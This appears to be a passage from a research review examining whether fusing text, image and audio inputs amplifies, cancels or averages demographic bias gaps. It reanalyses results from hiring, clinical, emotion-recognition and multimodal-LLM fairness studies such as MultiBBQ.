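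*DISCERN* (2026), a paper on medical models, gives an extreme case. Two measurements have a correlation of +ρ in patients with one disease state and −ρ in patients with the other. Neither measurement alone can distinguish the states, but a classifier that uses both has an error rate of arccos(ρ) ÷ π, or about 20% when ρ is 0.8. If the two groups were men and women instead, an early-fusion model could infer gender with about 80% accuracy, even if tests of each input alone found no gender information. A late-fusion system could not infer gender this way if it kept only each modality's own estimate of gender.

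A late-fusion rule that picks which of two models to trust is wrong whenever both models are, but a joint model is sometimes right in those cases. In *Oracle Complementarity Is Not Realizable Complementarity in Frozen-Encoder Audio-Visual Emotion Recognition* (2026), a classifier trained on the joined sound and video features was right on 69 to 227 clips in each test that both the sound-only and video-only models got wrong. It was still less accurate overall than a perfect choice between those two models would have been.

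Fairness researchers have applied the same decomposition with a protected attribute, such as gender, in place of the label. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) used it to separate disparity explained by a genuine job requirement from the rest. Dutta and Hamman (2023), in *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability*, illustrate why this is difficult. In their example, a coding test gives one group an undeserved extra point, but the employer ignores the test and hires on true ability. Ability is worth one point, and both groups are equally able. Applicants who scored exactly 1 have either the ability or the extra point, so the employer hires all those from the disadvantaged group and rejects all those from the other. Comparing applicants with equal scores therefore suggests discrimination, even though hiring doesn't depend on group.

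The decomposition classifies this apparent disparity as synergy between the hiring decision and the test score. The proposed measure of unexplained disparity counts only the unique information in the decision, so it is correctly zero. But because it ignores synergy, the measure can also miss real discrimination. If two employers share a model that accepts only men at one and only women at the other, the overall gap can be zero while each employer discriminates completely. Dutta and Hamman call this masked disparity, and it consists entirely of synergy, so an auditor needs to examine combinations of variables directly.

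### Why text and image errors correlate

Shared labels are the most obvious cause of correlated errors. Training a biography model and a photograph model on the same penalised ratings pushes their gaps in the same direction and can also make them misjudge the same individuals. If the raters disliked career breaks, for example, both models may underrate the same people, one because of dates in the biography and the other because of signs of age in the photograph.

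Models trained for separate tasks can still learn from the same source, the web. Image models often train on photographs paired with captions that people wrote online. If those captions tend to call women in white coats nurses and men in white coats doctors, an image model can learn the same stereotype that text models learn from similar sentences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) lists overlapping training data as one of three possible reasons language models from different companies make similar errors. The others are similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures, and the study can't separate the effects of the three.

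Contrastive alignment connects the modalities more directly by training an image encoder and a text encoder together, pulling the embeddings of matching images and texts closer and pushing all other pairs apart. In *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) argue that biases from the two encoders can compound when the encoders are aligned. Their review cites evidence that the resulting embeddings reveal patients' race and sex even after researchers remove explicit mentions from the text. It also cites an audit of four chest X-ray models in which fine-tuning raised accuracy but left demographic gaps the same or wider. They treat the idea that fine-tuning can't remove this bias only as a strong hypothesis, because the audit was small and is still at the workshop stage.

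The same review describes how aligning images with text could make error correlations differ between groups. Developers often use a language model to shorten clinical notes before training. Two patients with similar disease can then be treated as a mismatch when they appear in the same batch, so training pushes each patient's image away from the other's note. According to the review, this affects minority patients most. If so, image and text models might agree less about those patients than about others, though the review reports no measurement of this.

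van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave models the same information as text, as an image and as a mixture. Models answered more consistently when their text and image embeddings were closer together. Better alignment therefore has a drawback for pooling, because it makes the two modalities behave more like a single source.

In some systems, a captioning model first describes the photograph in text, and a language model then reads the description alongside the biography. Any stereotype in the language model now applies to both inputs, and the language model doesn't receive anything the caption left out. The effect on accuracy varies. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, had six multimodal models write a description of a video and then classify it from the description. Compared with classification from frames and sound, this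 lowered one model's macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1) for detecting hate speech from 0.74 to 0.63, but raised another's for sarcasm from 0.40 to 0.55.

### How strong the correlation is in practice

The largest measurements compare language models with one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

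In one pair, a Llama model that reads images and a related text-only model chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Adding image input evidently left most of the language model's errors on text questions unchanged.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions, and calculated each model's errors by subtracting human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. The researchers then simulated 20 employers who each pick a model at random and interview the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers' choices were independent.

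Some of this correlation may come from how errors are measured. If a human rater underrates a good résumé, every model that rates it correctly appears to make the same error. Spiro's figure has a similar problem. Three models forecast 568 yes-or-no events, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Because the outcome is the same for every model, two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and judged about 5.5% of the items potentially wrong, too few to explain most of the correlation they found.

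Agreement on the same wrong answer is less affected by this problem, and it can be very high. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

Measurements across modalities are scarcer and suggest weaker correlation. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tested models on questions about everyday culture, once as text and once with an image. Its accuracy figures are enough to calculate how far each model's errors on the two versions correlate:

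| Model | Right on text | Right with image | Right on both | Expected if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 92% | 61% | 58% | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 57% | 86% | 54% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Kimi-VL-2.8B | 52% | 83% | 49% | 43% | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 55% | 81% | 48% | 44% | 0.19 |

These values are low partly because the image version was so much easier. GPT-4o's accuracies on the two versions differed so much that its correlation could not exceed 0.39. The values also describe right and wrong answers rather than scores, so they don't show whether the correlation in a hiring screen would be above or below 0.31. Still, they suggest that text and images can remain fairly separate sources even inside one model. Different models also seem to disagree more on images than on text. In *SEAM* (2025), which poses equivalent problems in both forms, models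 from different families gave the same answer to 64% to 75% of the text versions but agreed substantially less often on the image versions.

Pipal and colleagues found that models often fail to use this separation. They compared classifications from a video's extracted text with classifications from its frames and sound. Depending on the model and dataset, 1% to 24% of decisions were right only from text, and 3% to 47% only from video. Choosing the correct classification whenever either input produced it would have raised macro-F1 by a median of 0.07 over the better input. Giving the model both inputs changed macro-F1 by a median of −0.003, and the results often closely followed those from one input alone. On the news videos, for instance, the combined results followed the video even for the three models that did better with text. If group gaps behave the same way, the fused gap in such a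 model will be close to the gap from one modality, which may not be the more accurate one.

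## What happens to group gaps in experiments that add modalities?

Several research teams have trained one model on each modality and another on the combination, then measured the gaps between groups for each model. Most used early fusion and reported gaps in accuracy, true-positive rates or AUC. The earlier predictions strictly apply only to average scores, log-odds and standardised gaps in systems that combine separate scores by a fixed rule. The experiments can therefore show how far the predictions extend to other metrics and kinds of fusion, but few could prove a prediction wrong.

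### Mock job interviews

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) recruited 733 people, mostly undergraduates, for *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, a separate paper from their study of 511 students. Each participant recorded answers to six interview questions, and usually four trained raters scored their hireability. Women outnumbered men 465 to 262, so the team selected 262 women whose average rating nearly matched the men's, leaving 524 participants.

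They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on three sets of features. Verbal features describe the words, paraverbal features the sound of the voice, and visual features the movements of the face and body. They repeated the training and testing 100 times with different splits of the data. In the table, accuracy is the rank correlation with the human ratings, and the selection-rate ratio is for an employer that selects the top 10%. The last column shows how well the same features predict gender, where 0.5 is chance.

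| Features | Accuracy | Accuracy gap (women − men) | Selection-rate ratio | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Paraverbal | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Visual | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Combined | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Both combined results are intermediate and very close to the plain averages of the three unimodal results, which are 0.087 for the accuracy gap and 0.75 for the ratio. No theorem guarantees this closeness. The averaging formula does not cover a forest trained on all 6,028 features, because such a forest is not an average of three forests. Each branch of each tree uses whichever available feature best separates high ratings from low ones, so a feature's influence depends on what information the other features already provide. Equal weights are also not the obvious choice. Weighting the three accuracy gaps by the number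 of features, 94% of which are verbal, would give 0.045, and weighting them by each model's accuracy would give 0.07.

Even a true average of the three scores would not necessarily have an accuracy gap equal to the average of their gaps. A correlation depends on the spread of the scores and how much their errors overlap, and a selection rate depends on who scores above the cut-off. The match with the plain average is probably a coincidence.

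Adding voice and video to the words raised accuracy by 0.01 but more than doubled the accuracy gap. The selection-rate ratios are harder to interpret. Because the ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher, chance alone keeps it below 1. Picking 52 of the 524 participants at random would give an average ratio of about 0.82. The verbal and paraverbal ratios of 0.87 are therefore no evidence of a gap. The combined ratio is only a little below the random average, while the visual ratio is much lower.

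The combined features predicted gender almost perfectly, mostly through voice pitch. Yet the voice-only forest, which also used pitch, had the same selection-rate ratio as the verbal forest. The matching probably explains this. Men and women had nearly equal average ratings, so the labels contained little or no overall penalty for a model to learn, however well it could infer gender.

Booth and colleagues then tried to remove the information about gender. They trained a forest to predict gender, deleted the ten most useful features, and repeated this until the remaining features predicted gender no better than chance. About 3,760 verbal features remained, but only 8 paraverbal features and almost no visual ones. The combined model's accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.38, its accuracy gap fell from 0.09 to zero, and its selection-rate ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

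By the definitions used here, the reduced combined model cancelled the accuracy gap, because its gap was smaller than those of the reduced unimodal models (0.01, 0.05 and 0.15). But it was only 0.01 smaller than the verbal model's, and the gap typically varied by 0.04 from one trial to the next. The combined model had also become almost entirely verbal, so the improvement may come as much from dropping voice and video as from removing gender. A gentler method, rescaling every feature separately for men and women, left the accuracy gap at 0.10 and raised the ratio only to 0.81. US law has banned adjusting scores by group in this way since 1991.

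### Zero gaps in models that can't tell cases apart

A model that gives everyone the same answer is a misleading baseline because it has no gap in selection rates or error rates. Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with hospital data in *The Multimodal Paradox*. They first predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted or sent home, using seven kinds of data that included chest X-rays, vital signs and triage records. Their system converted all seven into text, then combined the encoded texts in one model.

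The X-ray model predicted admission for practically everyone. Its selection rate was 100% for both white and non-white patients, and its true-positive rates for the two groups differed by 0.1 points. Its AUC was 0.513, barely better than guessing, while the triage model's was 0.764. But the X-ray model had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.756 versus 0.742. A model that always predicts admission gets a high F1 score when most patients are admitted.

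Sampath and colleagues started with the X-ray model and added the other modalities one at a time. Performance rose steadily, while selection rates fell and the gap between white and non-white patients widened. Some widening was almost inevitable, because a gap can open only once a model distinguishes between patients. True-positive rates fell at first, then recovered when the team added medical codes and arrival data.

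Their second task was to predict who would need intensive care within 24 hours:

| Data | AUC | Selected, white | Selected, non-white | TPR, white | TPR, non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram | 0.618 | 6.3% | 4.7% | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Events | 0.614 | 13.8% | 10.4% | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| Vital signs | 0.799 | 45.0% | 29.7% | 69.4% | 56.5% |

The vital-signs model has a 13-point gap in true-positive rates between groups, although Sampath and colleagues describe the disparities in their unimodal models as minimal. It is also the most accurate of the three, so a fused model is likely to rely on it. Selection rates and true-positive rates rose as they added modalities, which they interpret as a gain in fairness. Higher detection rates help patients, but fairness between groups depends on the difference between the groups' rates, which can grow while both rates rise.

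They also tested trained models with missing inputs by hiding each modality at random with a fixed probability. Performance declined even when only one or two of the less important modalities were missing, and they report that fairness declined too. A fused model that loses its X-rays is not equivalent to a model trained without them, because it learned to weight its inputs when all of them were present. Random hiding may also be an easier test than real missing data. Sampath and colleagues note that some patients lack test results because of cost, so missing data could affect one group more than another.

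Removing an input from a trained model can also produce a misleading gap of zero between groups. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) audited a TikTok moderation system that combines video with text from speech and on-screen captions. The system wrongly flagged 4 of 46 harmless clips in English (8.7%) and 2 of 12 harmless clips whose language the software couldn't identify (16.7%). Replacing the video with a blank frame eliminated this 8-point gap, but only because the system then flagged all 790 test clips. With so few harmless clips, the original gap was also well within what chance could produce.

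The audit did find one significant difference between languages, in how much text the system keeps before any model makes a decision. The system uses only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's text. This keeps a median of 76% of the text in English clips but 57% in Vietnamese ones, because the software splits Vietnamese into more pieces. One modality can therefore contain less information about one group before the modalities are combined. Subasi and Chudziak didn't retrain the system with a higher limit, so they don't know whether this changes any decisions.

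Models can also have zero gaps because they are very accurate, which leaves almost nothing for added modalities to amplify or cancel. *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (2024) reports selection-rate ratios of 1.00 for two linear classifiers on a Chinese dataset, both with video alone and with several combinations of modalities. Even the weakest classifier in the comparison was 86% accurate on audio.

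### Amplification in very small tests

The highest rates of amplification come from two studies with very little test data. Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR_XAI*, trained classifiers to detect depression from interview transcripts, voice features and measurements of facial movement. They tried every combination of the three and encoded the transcripts with two different models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision. The gaps are differences between men's and women's true-positive rates, in percentage points and without a sign:

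| Inputs | Qwen accuracy | Qwen gap | Phi accuracy | Phi gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 67.9% | 15.3 | 71.4% | 25.0 |
| Voice | 37.5% | 16.5 | 69.6% | 0 |
| Face | 30.4% | 0 | 35.7% | 20.6 |
| Text and voice | 30.4% | 5.9 | 57.1% | 38.8 |
| Text and face | 57.1% | 41.8 | 66.1% | 22.4 |
| Voice and face | 33.9% | 22.2 | 37.5% | 30.6 |
| All three | 60.7% | 30.6 | 62.5% | 10.6 |

Of the eight combinations, five amplify the gap, two are intermediate and one cancels. However, the test set has only 56 people, 17 of them depressed. Labelling nobody as depressed would be 69.6% accurate, and only one of the fourteen classifiers beats that, by classifying one more person correctly. If the 17 are split about evenly between men and women, changing the prediction for one of them moves the true-positive rate for that person's group by about 12 percentage points.

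The two zeros come from classifiers that gave everyone the same label, as Chiang and colleagues point out. The Phi model with all three inputs counts as intermediate only because its gap of 10.6 is larger than the failed voice model's zero. Without that zero, it would count as cancellation. The one case of cancellation, Qwen with text and voice, is no more accurate than labelling everyone as depressed. The paper's discussion suggests that adding modalities dilutes the bias in the text, but Qwen's gap doubled from 15.3 points with text alone to 30.6 with all three inputs.

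Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao (2021), in *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms*, used recordings of actors in scripted and improvised conversations. Their models sorted 7,380 utterances into five emotions. Gaps are again in percentage points without a sign, averaged over the emotions:

| Inputs | Accuracy | True-positive rate gap | F1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 29% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
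| Text | 65% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Video | 23% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Audio and text | 66% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Audio and video | 30% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Text and video | 65% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| All three | 65% | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Three of the four combinations amplify the gap when it is measured by true-positive rate, and only audio with video is intermediate. When the gap is measured by F1, only audio with text amplifies it, because the video model alone already has such a large gap. Whether amplification appears common therefore depends on the metric, even with the same models and test data.

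The test design is a bigger problem. The dataset has five recording sessions, each with one man and one woman. Schmitz and colleagues trained on the first four sessions and tested on half of the fifth, so every gender gap in the table is a difference between two people. The same gaps could appear if the woman acted more subtly or the man had a clearer microphone.

Even if the two speakers were interchangeable, the gaps would be too small to interpret. With about 370 test utterances each and 65% accuracy, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is larger than any of the true-positive rate gaps. The averages can also hide larger gaps for individual emotions. In every model that used text, the F1 score for anger was about 10 points lower for the woman. The text model's average gap is only 1.0, so gaps for other emotions must have offset this one.

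### Eye images and clinical notes

The best test of cancellation comes from *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which predicts glaucoma, an eye disease, in 2,000 test patients from an image of the eye and the patient's clinical notes. The paper mainly introduces a fairer training method, but it also reports results for image-only, text-only and plain early-fusion models. For each model, it gives each group's AUC averaged over six training runs. Readers can use these averages to calculate signed gaps, which most studies don't provide.

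The table shows AUC gaps in percentage points. A positive race gap means the model was more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, and a positive gender gap means it was more accurate for men than for women. The model that used only notes had a race gap of +3.4 and a gender gap of +0.8.

| Image network | Race gap, image | Race gap, fused | Gender gap, image | Gender gap, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
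| EfficientNet | −4.0 | +0.3 | +4.0 | +1.6 |
| ResNet | −2.7 | +1.0 | +5.8 | +2.1 |
| VGG | −2.9 | −2.9 | +4.9 | +4.6 |
| ViT | −5.7 | −0.4 | +4.4 | +1.7 |

For race, the image and the notes favour different groups, and the fused gap is smaller than either single-modality gap in all four cases, though by only 0.03 points for VGG. For gender, both modalities favour men, and all four fused gaps fall between the single-modality gaps. The averaging formula predicts this pattern for score gaps, but it need not hold for AUC in an early-fusion model.

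As with averaging, the fused gaps for three of the networks lie between the image and notes gaps, about three-quarters of the way to the notes gap for gender and about 60% of the way for race. With VGG, the fused gaps barely differ from the image gaps. That model seems to have made little use of the notes, since its overall AUC was 82.8%, compared with 87.1% for the notes alone. In this dataset, the fused gap depended heavily on which modality the model relied on. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) describes a method that controls this reliance by weighting each modality according to its measured fairness before fusion.

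The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Predictions from images and from notes were both more accurate for Asian patients than for white patients, and three of the gaps after fusion fell between the image and notes gaps, as expected. With VGG, however, gaps of +2.1 and +7.7 became −0.1 after fusion, which can't be an average of the two.

Zubair and colleagues also combined two kinds of eye image in a second dataset of the same size, with 3,000 test patients. Here both modalities always favoured the same group. The gender gap was intermediate in three of the four networks and cancelled by 0.01 points in the fourth. Of the eight race gaps (Black and Asian patients each compared with white patients in the four networks), four amplified, three cancelled and one was intermediate. With VGG, for example, AUC was lower for Black patients than for white patients by 3.5 points on one kind of image, 2.6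 on the other and 4.2 with the two combined. Gaps in the same direction can therefore amplify in AUC, as they do when a system adds log-odds.

Changing the metric can change the result for the same patients. In the dataset with notes, the gender gap in AUC was intermediate for all four networks, but the gap in selection rates was intermediate for two, amplified for one and cancelled for one. Zubair and colleagues also report sensitivity (the true-positive rate) at a threshold where 90% of healthy patients test negative. Sensitivity was higher for Black patients than for white patients by 1.4 points with images, 1.2 with notes and 3.4 with both. This suggests amplification where AUC showed cancellation, though the comparison is rough because the image model and the fused model used different networks.

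The test set with notes included 305 Black patients, so the sampling error in their AUC is roughly 2 points, about as large as several of the gaps. The four networks also use the same patients and text model, so their results provide much less evidence than four independent tests would.

The team's own method gives larger training updates to modalities learning slowly and to groups on which the model performs poorly. It had a higher AUC for every group than any of the plain fusion models, but its gender gap was 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for the plain model that used EfficientNet.

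### Early and late fusion on synthetic applicants

When Peña and colleagues added photographs to the competencies in FairCVtest, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between men's and women's scores was 0.171, about ten times the level in their unbiased scenarios. They didn't train a model on photographs alone, so the result can't be counted as amplification.

If both score distributions are normal and have the same spread, the divergence depends only on the standardised gap:

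divergence = (score gap ÷ standard deviation)² ÷ 2

On this assumption, a divergence of 0.171 corresponds to a standardised gap of 0.58. A tiny gap can also produce a large divergence if the scores are tightly packed. For example, if one model has a score gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15, its divergence is 0.06. If another has a gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, its divergence is 0.5, which is nine times as large even though the gap is a fifth of the size.

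This matters for *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment* (Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024), which used the same testbed to compare early and late fusion. It also reports on separate models trained on the competencies, biographies and photographs. The photograph model gave almost everyone a score between 0.39 and 0.44 with neutral labels, and showed the most extreme bias of the three unimodal models with biased labels. If its scores with biased labels still fell in that narrow a range, the raw gap can't have been more than about 0.05.

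With neutral labels, late fusion had the lowest divergence for both gender and ethnicity, which counts as cancellation. But it made larger errors than early fusion, because averaging in the photograph scores pulled everyone's score towards the middle. With biased labels, late fusion had both higher divergence and larger errors than early fusion. Swati and colleagues suggest that the separately trained models each learned a bias and that late fusion accumulated them.

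The standardised-gap prediction offers another explanation. Averaging three independent scores with equal spreads and equal gaps leaves the raw gap unchanged, but it multiplies the standardised gap by √3 and the divergence by 3. Raw score gaps for each model would help distinguish the two explanations.

Swati and colleagues conclude that early fusion has the most potential to be both accurate and fair, because its scores closely matched the labels. In the biased setting, though, the labels include the penalty, so a model that matches them reproduces it. Competencies alone did better than either kind of fusion when the labels were biased by gender, and biographies alone did better than either when the labels were biased by ethnicity. In each case, the input seems to have revealed little about the group that the labels penalised, so the model had no easy way to learn the penalty.

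*Small but Fair! Fairness for Multimodal Human-Human and Robot-Human Mental Wellbeing Coaching* (2024) found the opposite ranking. Averaging the predictions of separate models seemed to reduce gender and race bias compared with audio or facial data alone, while early fusion increased both. The paper suggests that early fusion combined features without regard to their associations with gender. On another dataset in the paper, multimodal models were often fairer than unimodal ones, and the smallest accuracy gap between genders fell from 0.04 to 0.02. Neither kind of fusion is reliably fairer, because the outcome depends on the labels, what each modality reveals and the metric.

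### Hateful memes

Meme moderation would be well suited to comparing group gaps in models that use text, images or both, because memes combine a picture with a short text and moderation errors can fall on particular groups. That comparison appears to be missing from the literature. Subasi and Chudziak found that earlier multimodal moderation studies reported only overall accuracy or results by language and did not analyze fairness.

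The best-known dataset would be a poor choice for testing how adding a modality changes group gaps. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) pairs many hateful memes with harmless versions that differ only in the picture or only in the text. For example, "love the way you smell today" is hurtful over a picture of a skunk and friendly over a picture of roses. A text-only model has to give both memes the same score. Unimodal models therefore perform badly by design, and their group gaps reveal little about a fused model, whose gaps may come entirely from the pairing of words and pictures.

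Individual errors suggest that both kinds of gap exist. *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (2022) examines harmless memes that VisualBERT, a model that reads text and images together, classified as hateful. One paired the word "dishwasher" with a picture of a woman, a combination the model had apparently learned to treat as a slur. Another contained the word "Islamic", and the paper attributes that error to the text alone. A few examples can't show how often each kind of error occurs.

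Some text-image systems generate their text from the image. *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (2025) used a captioning model to describe photographs of faces, then classified gender from the photograph and the description together. On one dataset, the system's measured bias was 12.4% lower than that of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. Because the description comes from the photograph, the improvement can't come from averaging two independent errors. It may come from the captioning model's training or from training the whole system on the task.

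### The results so far

The table counts every comparison above that has a numerical gap for each component and for the fused model. It leaves out the divergences from the hiring testbed because they depend on both the gap and the spread of the scores.

| Study | Inputs | Gap | Amplification | Cancellation | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth et al. | Words, voice, video | Accuracy, gender | 0 | 0 | 1 |
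| Booth et al. | Words, voice, video | Selection-rate ratio, gender | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Schmitz et al. | Text, audio, video | True-positive rate, gender | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Chiang et al. | Text, voice, face | True-positive rate, gender | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Zubair et al. | Eye image, notes | AUC, gender | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Zubair et al. | Eye image, notes | AUC, race | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Zubair et al. | Two eye images | AUC, gender | 0 | 1 | 3 |
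| Zubair et al. | Two eye images | AUC, race | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **12** | **10** | **16** |

Overall, 32% of the results show amplification, 26% show cancellation and 42% are intermediate. These shares are fairly close to the 25%, 25% and 50% predicted for standardised gaps that favour each group equally often, but this is little evidence for the prediction, because none of the studies measured standardised gaps and both modalities favoured the same group in most of the comparisons with known signs. Using F1 to score the results from Schmitz and colleagues would move two of them from amplification to intermediate. The classification of five eye-image results depends on margins of 0.1 points or less.

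The 38 comparisons use only five datasets, and 24 of the comparisons come from one paper. Eight of the twelve cases of amplification come from two tests, one with two speakers and one with 17 depressed people. Only one dataset pairs images with ordinary written text and has results that show which group each gap favours. It is also the only one in which the two modalities clearly favoured different groups, so all the evidence that opposite gaps cancel in a learned model comes from the same 305 Black patients.

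## Do multimodal language models add bias to the language model inside them?

A multimodal language model can take a picture along with a question and answer in words. In most tests, these models answer less cautiously when a picture shows who the people are than when text does. It is harder to establish whether combining the modalities causes the difference, because these models don't produce the separate text and image scores that the earlier comparisons used.

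Developers usually build such a model around an existing language model:

1. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. A connector converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The results are called image tokens.
3. The language model receives the image tokens and the word tokens as one sequence and generates an answer one token at a time.

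As *OPD-V* (2026) explains, each new token depends on the picture, the question and the answer so far. This is early fusion, so there is no separate image score to pool. Auditors therefore use ablation, in which they remove or change one input and measure how the answers change. They can leave out the picture, replace it with a blank one, pair the picture with text that doesn't identify anyone's group, or supply a picture and text that conflict.

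None of these tests runs the original language model. Training on pictures often changes the language model's weights, so the version inside a multimodal model may treat text differently from the original. Ablation would miss any bias that this training added to how the model handles text.

### MultiBBQ

The largest ablation study, *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), tested 28 models, the newest from 2025. Its dataset, MultiBBQ, adapts 410 scenarios from BBQ, a text-only set of questions about stereotypes. Each scenario comes with generated pictures of two people who differ in gender, race, religion or age. In one scenario, a man and a woman see a counsellor, and the model must say which of them wants to quit science. The possible answers are the person on the left, the person on the right and "unknown".

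The questions come in three forms:

- In the image-only form, the picture shows the situation and nothing indicates the answer, so "unknown" is correct.
- In the ambiguous form with text, the text describes the situation but mentions only "the person on the left" and "the person on the right". "Unknown" is again correct.
- In the disambiguated form, the text adds that the woman is very good at science and the man had a terrible time in his maths class. The model has to find the man in the picture.

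The Fairness Score is the percentage of correct answers. The Bias Score is the percentage of answers that follow the stereotype, leaving out disambiguated questions for which the stereotyped answer is correct. Both scores count "unknown" as an answer, but BBQ's original bias score leaves it out, so a model that answers "unknown" to 90 out of 100 questions and splits the other ten evenly appears perfectly unbiased. Each total is a harmonic mean, so one bad result lowers the mean sharply. For the Bias Score, the calculation uses 100 minus the score.

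| Model | Fairness, image only | Fairness, ambiguous with text | Fairness, disambiguated | Total fairness | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 99 | 25 | 49 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 100 | 38 | 65 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 94 | 86 | 90 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85 | 91 | 91 | 89 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 67 | 91 | 66 | 22 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 6 | 9 | 81 | 10 | 44 |

The GPT models rarely stereotype, but they often refuse to answer when the text gives the answer. Many open models instead guess when they should answer "unknown". Telling GPT-4o to reason before answering raised its total fairness score from 49 to 81, but it lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 74 to 67. The models ranked nearly the same on photographs of real faces as on generated pictures, with a correlation of 0.98.

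Neither score is a group gap as defined earlier. A model that guesses at random on every ambiguous question has a low Fairness Score even if it treats both groups identically.

### One study, two conclusions

Chen and colleagues report that adding text to a picture makes models fairer, and also that multimodal models amplify the bias of the language models inside them. Both statements fit the data because they use different baselines. For the second, the team replaced the pictures with blank ones for 21 open models. The table gives Fairness Scores on ambiguous questions:

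| Model | Image only | Image and text | Blank image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 67 | 81 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29 | 60 | 75 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 44 | 53 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 15 | 11 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77 | 78 | 63 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 17 points higher with both inputs than with the picture alone, and 13 points lower than with the text and a blank picture. For 14 of the 21 models, including this one, the score with both inputs lies between the other two. Four models score lower with both inputs than in either other condition, two score higher and one ties.

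The gain from adding text could also be due to a difference in the pictures. The image-only pictures show a scene such as a courthouse, while the pictures that accompany text are portraits against a plain background. A model may guess less because a portrait suggests less of a story. *Melange*, the comparison of 23 models mentioned earlier, avoids this problem by adding a neutral description to the same picture. Adding the description slightly lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fairness, from 0.66 to 0.64, but raised fairness by an average of 0.05 across all 23 models. It mostly helped the models whose fairness had fallen most when the test switched from text to pictures.

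### Problems with the blank image

On ambiguous questions, 18 of the 21 models were less fair with the real picture than with the blank one, and the average loss was 11 points. The total scores overstate the loss, because the totals for blank pictures leave out the image-only questions, which are often the hardest. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's total falls from 87 with blank pictures to 66 with real ones, but it falls only to 77 if the image-only questions are left out of both totals.

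As the paper describes the test, a blank picture removes the demographic information along with the rest of the image. A model that can't tell which person is the woman can't stereotype her. The blank condition could therefore look fairer even if combining text and images added no bias.

In the published scores, the 21 models answered 79% of the disambiguated questions correctly on average without pictures, compared with 75% with them, even though without a picture they should have had no way to tell whether the man was on the left or the right. When they guessed on ambiguous questions, they should have picked the stereotyped person about half the time, but they did so about 65% of the time. The wording used with blank pictures probably still identified the groups. The percentages also imply that the number of disambiguated questions in the Bias Score differed between the two runs, so the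 runs can't have used exactly the same questions and answer keys.

If the wording did identify the groups, the test compares learning someone's group from words with learning it from a picture. On ambiguous questions, switching to pictures made the models guess more often, but most of the extra guesses went against the stereotype. "Unknown" answers fell from 54% to 43%, while stereotyped answers rose only from 30% to 32%.

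Across the 21 models, the two sets of Fairness Scores on ambiguous questions have a correlation of 0.91. Chen and colleagues conclude that multimodal models largely inherit their fairness from the language model. That is plausible, but each pair of scores comes from the same multimodal model, and a general tendency to answer "unknown" would raise both.

A blank picture can also affect the answers itself. Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, had six models write stories about a man and a woman, using a prompt with a related picture, with a blank picture or with no picture. Another language model judged which character had the higher status. The table shows how much more often that was the man, in percentage points, among stories with a status difference:

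| Model | Related picture | No picture | Blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −13 | −8 | +1 |
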